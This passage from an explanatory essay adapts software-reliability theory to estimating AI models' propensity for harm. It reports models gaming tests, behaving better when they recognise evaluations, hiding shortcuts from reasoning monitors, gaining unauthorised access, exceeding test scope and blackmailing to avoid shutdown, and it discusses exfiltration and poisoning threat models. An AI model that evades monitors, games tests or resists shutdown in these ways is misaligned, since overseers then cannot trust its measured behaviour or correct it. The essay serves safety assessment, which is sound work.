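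Software engineers had this idea long before language models. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, set out the version that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Imagine every program that could be written to meet a set of requirements. Developing a program amounts to drawing one of them at random, and the development method determines how likely each one is. Let S(π) be the probability of drawing program π, and let υ(π, x) be 1 if that program fails on demand x and 0 if it does not. Then

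θ(x) = Σ S(π) υ(π, x)

is the share of possible programs, weighted by their probabilities, that fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee thought of θ(x) as the difficulty of the demand. For language models, each model's per-context probability p(x) would take the place of υ. The two quantities are easy to confuse: p(x) is an average over repeated runs of one model, while θ(x) is an average over models that training could have produced.

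Averaging θ(x) over the operating conditions gives the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on a randomly drawn demand. As with the mixed population of crews, there may be no single program with this failure rate.

Eckhardt and Lee used the model to explain why programs by separate teams tend to fail together. On any one demand, two separately drawn programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Across random demands, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)², which equals

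(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, one possible program in ten fails on each hard demand, and no program fails on the others. A randomly drawn program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Two randomly drawn programs both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if they failed independently. This is because a failure by the first program shows that the demand is hard, and the second then has a 10% chance of failing. Training a second model with a new seed is therefore better than using a second copy, but the two models' failures would still coincide more often than if they were independent. Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to teams that use different methods. If the demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other, double failures can be rarer than if the failures were independent.

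### The probability of imperfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, used the same population to make a statement closer to a propensity claim. They considered protection systems, such as those at nuclear plants, in which either of two programs can shut the plant down. Program A is complex and will sometimes fail. Program B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail.

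Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection, p_B, as the chance that a program drawn from everything B's development process could produce is imperfect. If program A fails on a share p_A of demands, the system fails on a random demand with probability at most p_A × p_B. The two probabilities can be multiplied, unlike the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, because imperfection is a property of the whole program. Once p_A and p_B are known, a failure by A on one demand gives no information about whether B is imperfect. The product is an upper bound because Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

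If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and 1% of the programs that B's process could yield are imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. That figure is an average over all the programs the process could yield, most of which do not exist, but a plant has one particular program B. The two programs never fail together if B is perfect, but they could fail together on as many as 1 demand in 1,000 if it is imperfect.

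Littlewood and Rushby treat p_B as aleatory because it describes the chance in drawing a program, and they treat doubt about its value as epistemic. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), shows that people had been using "probability of perfection" to mean two different things. One is a property of the population of possible programs and indicates how good the development process is. The other is somebody's confidence that a particular program, which "is either perfect or not", is perfect.

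One way to tell a proportion of programs from a degree of confidence in one program is to ask whether it makes sense to be unsure of the number. An assessor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the programs from a process are imperfect, because the 1% is a claim about the process and could be wrong. But if an assessor is 99% confident that a particular program is perfect, it makes no sense to add a confidence level to the 99%, because that number already expresses their confidence. Zhao's calculations for a particular system replace the population's p_B with an unknown that can only be 0 or 1, and the assessor has a credence about which it is.

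For a language model, too, a 1% failure probability can describe the training process, meaning that one training run in a hundred produces a model that would sabotage. It can also describe an assessor's 99% confidence that a particular model from that process would not sabotage. The failure rate of the process can be a good reason for that confidence if the assessor knows nothing that sets this model's training run apart from the others.

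### How much training runs differ

To use this population, an assessor has to know how often its members have the disposition. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that developers directly claim that a run of a given recipe falls below some standard with at most a stated probability. The recipe specifies the starting model, the data, the training procedure and the software, and each run uses a new seed.

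In one case, the recipe trained RoBERTa-large, a small and fairly old language model, on 2,000 examples from a data set about made-up answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the standard, and several of those did little better than guessing. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no run scored. Seeds can therefore produce a two-peaked population like the one Joe and Boring suspect among reactor crews.

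In other experiments, the seed strongly affected some behaviours and barely affected others. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers ran the same training three times to make a model reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, and at similar length, but the share of replies that never gave an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Training meant to change the model's style also made it give more stereotyped answers with all three seeds, but the increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points.

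Three runs are too few to measure such variation well. The researchers who trained the Greek models estimated a standard deviation between runs of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even a few runs can be useful, though, because a developer with only one of the three models could have reported 3% or 41% for the missing answers, depending on the model, and had no reason to doubt it.

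There is also evidence that repeated training runs can produce models that behave similarly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five training runs on documents drawn at random from the same large pool. The five models preferred one coding style to another at very similar rates, even though each rate came from only 200 to 245 usable replies. The comparison covered one setting on one model, and it tested the effect of drawing different documents, not of every random choice in training.

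*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies a more worrying behaviour, in which training a model on a narrow task can sometimes make it misbehave in many unrelated situations. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found none that taught the narrow task equally well and led to better behaviour elsewhere. The data seem to matter more than luck for this side effect. A harmful disposition that works this way would appear in nearly every training run or nearly none, so the population of models would be almost as uniform as a set of copies.

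How much the training seed matters also depends on the model's size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After an early period of agreement, the models diverged. The larger ones later grew similar again, while the smallest never did, which might mean that today's much larger models depend less on the seed. However, the models agreed less about rare words than about common ones, so close agreement on ordinary text is weak evidence that two models would agree about a rare and harmful action.

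Few of these experiments deal with the safety training that a propensity claim depends on. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier studies compared language models from several pretraining seeds, but none of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests. No one knows how often a harmful disposition would appear across repeated runs of a leading model's full training, and those runs would be extremely expensive.

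Developers test a model before release, correct some of the faults they find and may discard versions that do badly, so a released model is not a random draw from the models its recipe could produce either. Popov and Littlewood make the same point about ordinary software, where debugging changes both how reliable the programs are and how much their failures overlap. The relevant population for a released model is therefore the runs that would have passed the same tests and received the same corrections. This selection does not make a disposition rarer if the disposition never appears in tests.

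### The developer's earlier models

A developer's earlier models have an advantage over hypothetical training runs because they exist and millions of people may have used them. Developers, including Anthropic, cite their earlier models in safety arguments. A probability over this population would be the share of the developer's models that turned out to have the disposition.

The share is hard to estimate because there are so few models. Suppose a developer has released ten, and none had the disposition. If each had the same independent chance of having it, the upper limit on that chance is 26% with 95% confidence, by the formula for demands without a failure. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 models, none with the disposition.

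The ten models are also not independent draws, because successive models often share data and methods. A flaw in the process could affect all of them. A clean record means only that nobody noticed the disposition. If use and testing would have exposed it in only half of the models that had it, the upper limit rises from 26% to 52%.

The new model is also usually more capable than its predecessors, and the developer has often changed the training. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, the previous model's record predicted common misbehaviour at least as well as the simulation on average, but it did not predict the rise in lying about tools. An assessor could only discover such changes by examining the new model.

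Littlewood and Rushby conclude that, for ordinary software, knowing how developers built a system is of limited use in estimating how reliable it is. Engineers know that certain methods improve reliability, but usually not by how much, even on average. They generally know nothing about how much a method contributed to one particular system, which can be very different from the average.

The record of similar earlier systems has some limited use in assessing a new one. Zhao devotes a chapter to this kind of reasoning, in which the record changes the assessor's belief about the development process, and that belief changes their confidence in the new product. The method gave counter-intuitive results when assessors stated only very limited prior beliefs, and they had to commit to more before it became useful. For AI models, they would have to commit to, among other things, how similar the new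 model is to the old ones, which cannot be determined from the old models' record.

### All comparable models

An assessor who finds ten models too few can include those of other developers. The probability would then be the share of all comparable models that have the disposition. This sample is larger and includes training methods the developer has not tried. But somebody has to decide which models are comparable. Including older or weaker models, for example, would probably lower the share capable of secret sabotage without making the new model any safer.

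The larger sample also contains less information than you would expect from its size. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 language models on ten sets of test questions. For each of the 703 pairs, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the maximum.

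They then sorted the pairs by how similarly the two models wrote in reply to a separate set of open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with file compression, because two replies that share many patterns compress together into a smaller file. The corrected agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Models that wrote less alike therefore shared fewer errors, but even the least similar pairs shared more than chance would explain.

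Shared mistakes in exam questions are not shared harmful dispositions. But the causes of such mistakes, which probably include overlapping training data, could also give models similar dispositions. If the correlation between any two models' dispositions were 0.1, a sample of 38 would be worth only about 8 independent models for estimating the share that has the disposition, because

38 / (1 + 37 × 0.1) ≈ 8.

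A sample of crews can lose information in the same way, but an analyst can usually add more crews, whereas only a few organisations train leading AI models.

### From a population to a prior

Each of the last three populations can help an assessor choose a prior. Suppose an assessor thinks a training recipe is equally likely to be sound or flawed, where a sound recipe never produces the disposition and a flawed one produces it in one run in ten. The credence that the released model has the disposition is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. Now suppose the developer trains 20 more models from the same recipe and a reliable examination finds the disposition in none of them. A flawed recipe would produce this result only about 12% of the time, so the credence that the recipe is flawed falls to about 11%, and the credence that the released model has the disposition to about 1.1%.

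Suppose the developer trains thousands of models and finds the disposition in exactly one in ten. The assessor then knows all there is to know about this population and assigns a 10% credence that the released model has the disposition. More training runs would not change that credence. The released model either has the disposition or lacks it, and the assessor can find out which only from evidence about that model.

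Earlier models and comparable models from other developers can inform the prior in the same way, with less weight the more they differ from the new one. Assessors have to judge how much weight to give them, so two careful assessors with the same records could reasonably start with different credences. Copies of the model are the right population for measuring how often it fails, but they add nothing to a prior about which disposition it has beyond what tests of the model itself would show.

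An assessor could also check their own record, as in Barrett and colleagues' comparison with weather forecasting. About one in twenty of the models that the assessor gave a 5% chance of having a harmful disposition should turn out to have it. But an assessor makes far fewer judgements than a weather forecaster, and may never learn whether some of them were right.

The share of dangerous crews in a population averages out across many plants. The share of harmful training runs would average out too if a developer trained a new model from scratch for each of a thousand customers. In practice, the developer trains one model and gives it to every customer.

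## When testing and use do not measure the same behaviour

Customers give the same model different instructions, connect it to different tools and sometimes train it further. A failure rate from the developer's tests applies to a customer only if the customer is still using the tested model, the model behaves in use as it did in the tests, and the testers noticed its failures.

### What counts as the same model

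A model's disposition covers every situation the model could meet, so moving the model to a new situation does not change the disposition. The situation includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or customer places before every conversation), the model's tools, and any notes from earlier tasks that the software stores and shows it again. Further training can change the disposition because it changes the model's weights.

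| Change after testing | Operating conditions, D(x) | Per-context probabilities, p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| New users or tasks | Change | Stay the same |
| New system prompt, tools or memory | Change, often to contexts nobody has tested | Stay the same |
| New temperature setting | Stay the same | Can change |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Stay the same | Can change in any context |

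Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. If those safeguards sit outside the model and only block requests and replies, one claim about the model's propensities could cover both products, although the chance of harm reaching anyone would differ.

A fixed disposition gives limited reassurance, because a small change in context can have a large effect on behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers when the system prompt only identified the model, and in 94.3% when the prompt also described the conversation as an evaluation. The weights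 were the same both times. A developer who changes a sentence in the system prompt may therefore have to measure r again, even though there is no new disposition to assess.

If a model's notes from one task become part of the context for the next, D(x) also depends on what the model has already done. The failure rate can then drift even if the weights and the users stay the same, and one failure can make the next more likely.

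Fine-tuning creates a new disposition, but much of the old one may survive. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the model Olmo3-32B after three successive stages of training. It found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, and this pattern was almost identical at all three stages. Yet the share of replies showing some sign that the model knew it was being tested rose from 3.4% after the first stage to 6.1% after the last.

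Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training and from fine-tuning on example replies, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning (training by reward). They warn that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) notes that some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and offers a way to measure which training pressures are responsible. So an assessor cannot assume that a late or minor stage of training left the failure rate unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for self-driving cars showed that even modest doubt about whether a new version is as good as the old one can require a great deal of new testing.

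### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability could fail at different rates in tests and in use, even with the same weights, tools and tasks.

Researchers can ask a model after a task whether it was a test, look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, or examine its internal calculations. These methods can give very different answers. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from AISI, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it was a test and also counted how often they mentioned testing unprompted. Apollo Research made similar counts of unprompted remarks when it tested two OpenAI models, according to the news site Forkast. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a procedure for Anthropic's own tests in which an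 investigator examines the model's internals and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness are linked to a concrete choice the model made.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 45.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mentioned a test unprompted, same two models | 11.0% | 2.3% |
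| Mentioned an alignment test unprompted | 43% (a GPT-5.5 version) | 16% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

Unprompted remarks are a poor measure of how often a model recognises tests. The later of the two Claude Opus models identified tests far more often when asked, but mentioned them far less often unprompted. The fall from 43% to 16% for OpenAI's models could mean that the newer one recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises as many and mentions fewer. Asking is also imperfect, because the question may suggest the idea of a test to a model that had not considered it while working.

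Heidari and colleagues found the same mismatch in six models with public weights. A simple measurement of each model's internals distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of the replies to test prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. Across prompts, the internal measurement was almost unrelated to whether the reply showed such awareness. The test prompts also differed from the conversations in topic and style, so the measurement may have picked up some of those differences instead.

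Donnelly and colleagues built their § model to check such methods against a known answer. They trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning, so that only the symbol in its final answer would show that it had recognised one. They tried ten simple internal measurements and two more elaborate techniques, without giving any of them information about what the symbol meant. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. Assessors therefore cannot yet separate the test runs in which the model recognised the test from the others.

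Testers can still calculate how much recognition weakens their evidence. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the model recognised 45.5% of them as tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when AISI asked, only 1,635 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate in those conditions rises to about 0.18%. At 90% recognition the limit is 1%, and at 100% the tests set no limit, as with the disposition that never appeared in the 300-test example.

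Partial recognition is therefore not very damaging if the recognised tests are otherwise like the rest. But the most tempting tasks may also be the easiest to recognise, in which case the unrecognised tests will mostly be ones in which the model had little reason to misbehave.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Recognition makes a test misleading only if the model acts on it. Let a be the share of test runs that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real tasks that it takes for tests. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and f₀ its failure rate when it does not. If the tasks are otherwise alike,

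failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (a − b)(f₀ − f₁).

The gap is zero if tests are no more recognisable than real tasks, or if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 is closer to a than to f₀ − f₁. It shows that awareness affected some choices, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

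To estimate f₀ − f₁, a researcher has to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to elicit cheating. Some runs began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

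Suppose both versions treated 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks as tests. Fable 5.2 would then cheat in about 12% of tests and 33% of comparable real tasks, while Fable 5.1 would cheat in about 54% and 57%. Fable 5.1's test result would be much worse, but much closer to its rate of cheating on real tasks. This is only an illustration, since peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment, calls the results very tentative and changed the instructions for only one task. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised the test in some of the runs without the extra line, in which case f₀ is higher than 34%.

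Other experiments have had mixed results. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed reasoning about tests and found that the rate of covert actions changed. In the same year, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested, and the effects differed in size and direction between models. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues inserted and removed remarks about testing in several reasoning models with public weights, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. The size of f₀ − f₁ therefore has to be measured on the model in question.

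Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. If the models acted more freely because they believed they were in a simulation, f₁ was higher than f₀, and the tests overstated how often the models would do the same in ordinary work.

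Training can make a model behave differently in tests and in use without anyone intending it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models received harmful and harmless prompts in different styles. They learned to behave safely when the context looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like real use. The researchers had deliberately built loopholes into the training, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

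These findings have already affected safety assessments. METR thought conclusions about propensity in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report might be overconfident, and listed evaluation awareness among its concerns. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model, because remarks about being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the results would have been unreliable.

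### Failures nobody notices

Even if a model behaves the same in tests and in use, a measured failure rate counts only detected failures. If a checker catches a share d of failures and raises no false alarms, the measured rate is d × r, where r is the true failure rate. Dividing the measured rate by d would correct it, but d is hard to know and can change between model versions.

Google ran into this problem when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happened in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common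 in the solutions, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would conclude that the model had improved by about 10%, when it had become 26% worse. The checker's d would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.64. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

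The finding fits earlier warnings. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, showed that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more shortcuts than checking only its actions and outputs. It also warned that training against such a check may teach the model to hide its shortcuts. In small-scale experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising only the final answer can have a similar effect. Models penalised for admitting in their answers that they had cheated also left it out of their reasoning. Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for it, but adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading the model's reasoning.

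The same correction applies when the checker detects no failures. If it detects none in 3,000 tests, the results support the claim that d × r is below 0.1%. If d is 0.64, r could be as high as about 0.16%. If the checker misses every failure of some kind, the tests give no information about that kind.

False alarms, by contrast, make the figure too high. Suppose a model fails in 1 task in 10,000, and a checker catches 90% of failures but also flags 1 good task in 1,000. In a million tasks, it will flag 90 real failures and about 1,000 good tasks, so the share of tasks flagged will be roughly 11 times the failure rate. The flagged tasks then need review, and reviewers also make mistakes. When peralice first read the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong because Fable 5.2's account of its work looked honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its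 code.

It can also take a long time to find every case. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, so the company did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and without it the model could not fail in this way.

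### Harm that depends on the occasion

A model may cause harm only when its inputs suggest a good opportunity, for instance when it has the necessary access and nobody seems to be checking. Even if its disposition never changes, its failure rate will depend on how often such opportunities arise.

Suppose a model sabotages its task whenever conditions are favourable, and only then. In the developer's tests, which staff watch closely, conditions are favourable in 1 task in 100,000. In a company that has given the model wide permissions, they are favourable in 1 task in 1,000. The model has a 97% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure, but a 95% chance of at least one failure in the company's first 3,000 tasks.

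This is the patchy model again, except that a clean record may make favourable occasions more common by persuading the company to give the model more access and check it less. The record would then be less relevant as evidence for that decision. With an ordinary software fault, the frequency of the bad input usually doesn't depend on how much people trust the program.

A tester can construct an occasion that looks favourable and see what the model does. If the model treats the occasion as real, the result is a direct estimate of p(x) for that kind of occasion. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The share of runs that ended in blackmail estimated p(x) in those scenarios, not r.

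In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claims that unknown, pervasive, severe misalignment is "very unlikely". For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The first claim is about how likely the model is to have a particular disposition. The second also depends on how often those contexts arise and how much damage would follow, so it could become false even if the model did not change. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

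Human error probabilities do not help with this comparison because they exclude deliberate harm. Swain and Guttmann's tables cover tasks such as reading displays, changing valves and following written procedures, and none gives a probability of sabotage. The human equivalent of a model's 0.01 probability of sabotage would be the frequency of sabotage by plant staff, not an operator's 0.01 probability of forgetting a valve.

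That frequency would also depend on how often the occasion arises. Suppose one operator in 10,000 would damage a safety system if left alone with it. A plant that always has two people present would have less sabotage than one where operators are sometimes alone, even though its operators are no more trustworthy. If the same occasion arose at many plants at once, separate operators would mostly act independently, while copies of one AI model would tend to act the same way, like copies of the all-or-nothing model.

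### People also behave differently when observed

The gap between tests and use also exists for human operators, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. The crews in the Halden study knew they were in a simulator and could expect something to go wrong, so their failure rates may not match those of a crew on a quiet night shift. As with AI tests, a human error probability based on simulator data needs an argument that the behaviour carries over to real operation.

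For routine tasks, engineers can compare operators' simulator results with plant records, which omit unnoticed errors but come from ordinary work rather than a test. Operators also respond differently to observation, so some of the distortion may average out across a population. Copies of a model share any such response, so averaging over them would not reduce the distortion.

Developers can narrow the gap by making tests more like use, which reduces a − b in the formula. Williams and colleagues found that when they continued real ChatGPT conversations with a new model, signs of evaluation awareness were about as common as in real traffic and much rarer than in traditional tests. If a and b are nearly equal, the test rate will be close to the rate in use, even for a model that behaves very differently when it recognises a test. But their method relies on past contexts, so it will test few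 of the situations that arise only after a company gives a model new powers. It is also harder to apply to agents, because their tools depend on outside systems that keep changing and that the tester has to imitate.

Monitoring a model in use counts failures where they occur, so no rate has to be carried over from tests. It works only for failures that someone can detect and that do limited damage before anyone responds. The resulting rate also describes monitored use. If the company later stops monitoring, a model that had avoided failures only because it was monitored could begin to fail.

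## How to state a propensity claim about one model

A company that measures a failure rate while monitoring a model has to count the monitoring as part of its claim. "The model is unlikely to destroy backups" omits this and most of the other information a customer would need. A complete claim about the server model might read as follows:

> Version 3.1 of the model deleted backups without permission in 2 of 20,000 tasks when run with the developer's standard prompt, full command-line access and live monitoring. The developer drew the tasks at random from its customers' work in October. A program flagged every deletion in the backup logs, and two engineers reviewed each flag. The failure rate was 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800. The developer is 90% confident that the rate for these customers will stay below 1 in 2,000 for the next six months. It has a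 3% credence that the model deletes backups in more than 1 in 100 tasks of some kind that did not occur in October. The developer reran each failed task ten times, and the model failed in 14 of the 20 reruns, so failures are likely to recur in the same contexts. The claim no longer applies if the weights, prompt, permissions or monitoring change, or if the model fails seven or more times in a month of 20,000 tasks.

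A propensity claim about one model covers the model and its set-up, the behaviour and who judges it, the operating conditions, and the unit and time span. It also includes the measured rate with its interval, the developer's credences, the dependence between failures, and what would void the claim.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The set-up matters because one model can behave very differently under two prompts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Across all models, stricter prompts cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A cheating rate reported without its prompt could therefore be too high or too low for someone who uses a different prompt.

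The measured rate also depends on who judges the behaviour and what they divide by. Kouremetis audited every run and found that 37.1% of passes under the basic prompt involved cheating. One earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered other runs, so the judging explains only part of the gap. Dividing the same cheating passes by all runs instead of by passes lowers Kouremetis's figure to about 15%, because the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average.

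If a developer leaves out the operating conditions, readers will assume their own. In the earlier server example, the model failed on about 6 tasks in 10,000, mostly in the 1% of tasks where deleting the backups was the only way to finish on time. If 10% of a customer's tasks were like that, the model would fail on about 51 in 10,000.

The unit can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model fails on 1 command in 10,000, independently each time, and a typical task takes 200 commands. The model then fails at least once in about 2% of tasks, so a customer who runs 50 tasks a day should expect about one failed task a day on average. Reporting "a failure probability of 0.01%" without a unit would badly mislead anyone who took it as the rate per task. The claim also needs a time span, because the users, their tasks and the model's stored notes all change.

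Without a confidence interval, an observed failure rate of zero looks the same whether it comes from 30 tests or 30,000. At 95% confidence, the first result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, and the second only with rates up to 0.01%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling variation under the tested conditions. A credence should reflect other doubts as well, such as whether the judge missed failures or the model would behave differently in an untested context. Barrett and colleagues say developers can either make a strong claim with less confidence, such as that the system poses no risk of a certain kind, or claim with more confidence only that the probability of harm is below some limit. For example, an assessor might be 60% confident that a model never deletes backups and 97% confident that it does so on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. Someone who reads only "97%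 confident that the model is safe" cannot tell which claim the 97% refers to.

A customer who plans to use several copies, or to retry failed tasks, also needs to know how failures depend on each other. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs, which works out to one for each combination of model, challenge and prompt. That is enough to compare prompts, but not to show whether a model that cheated on a challenge once would cheat on it every time. The reruns in the example give a rough answer for the server model.

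A developer should decide what would void a claim before seeing the evidence, when there is less temptation to explain failures away. If the server model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a month of 20,000 tasks will produce two failures on average, and seven or more in only about one month in 220. Seven failures in a month would therefore be good evidence that the claim no longer holds.

### Anthropic's claims of August 2026

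Few published claims have all these parts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is one of the most detailed attempts, and it contains several kinds of claim about the same models. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The section on misalignment concerns Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic considers eight ways such a model could use its access within an organisation to make serious harm more likely later, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying its own weights to outside computers.

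The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition of misalignment and paraphrases the related terms. One computation that a model performs in one context is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave). Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight harms. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it occurs under conditions narrow enough for both to miss it.

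This definition covers misaligned computations whether or not anyone can observe them. A judge might need tools for reading a model's internals that do not yet exist, so nobody can count all misaligned computations. Anthropic has to rely on the ones that show up in a model's actions or written reasoning.

A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, sets out how the company combines its claims. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

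probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent.

The total is the sum over three kinds, which the post rates as follows on the basis of Anthropic's claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
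| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with expected harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The claim about known misalignment is close to a claim about a rate. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the open questions are how often they do it and how much damage follows, and both can be measured. "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" combines frequency and damage without giving a unit. The evidence was also incomplete, because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's cybersecurity test when the report came out. Mythos 5 exceeded the scope of that test in nine of 43 runs. The claim needs counts like this, although this one comes from a single task.

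"Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" is a credence about whether the models have such a disposition. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, each with its own likelihood term:

- Experience with earlier models makes the disposition "unlikely". Anthropic trained them in similar ways and saw nothing of the kind in them.
- Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely". The resulting misbehaviour was obvious, and the company doubts that ordinary training would produce it on that scale.
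- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it, because a model would have to misbehave in use after showing no sign of it in training.
- The company's own alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model, makes it "unlikely".

These arguments share an assumption, so together they provide less support than the same number of independent arguments would. The assumption is Anthropic's Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If that claim is wrong, earlier models could have hidden the disposition too, and clean tests would be little evidence that it is absent.

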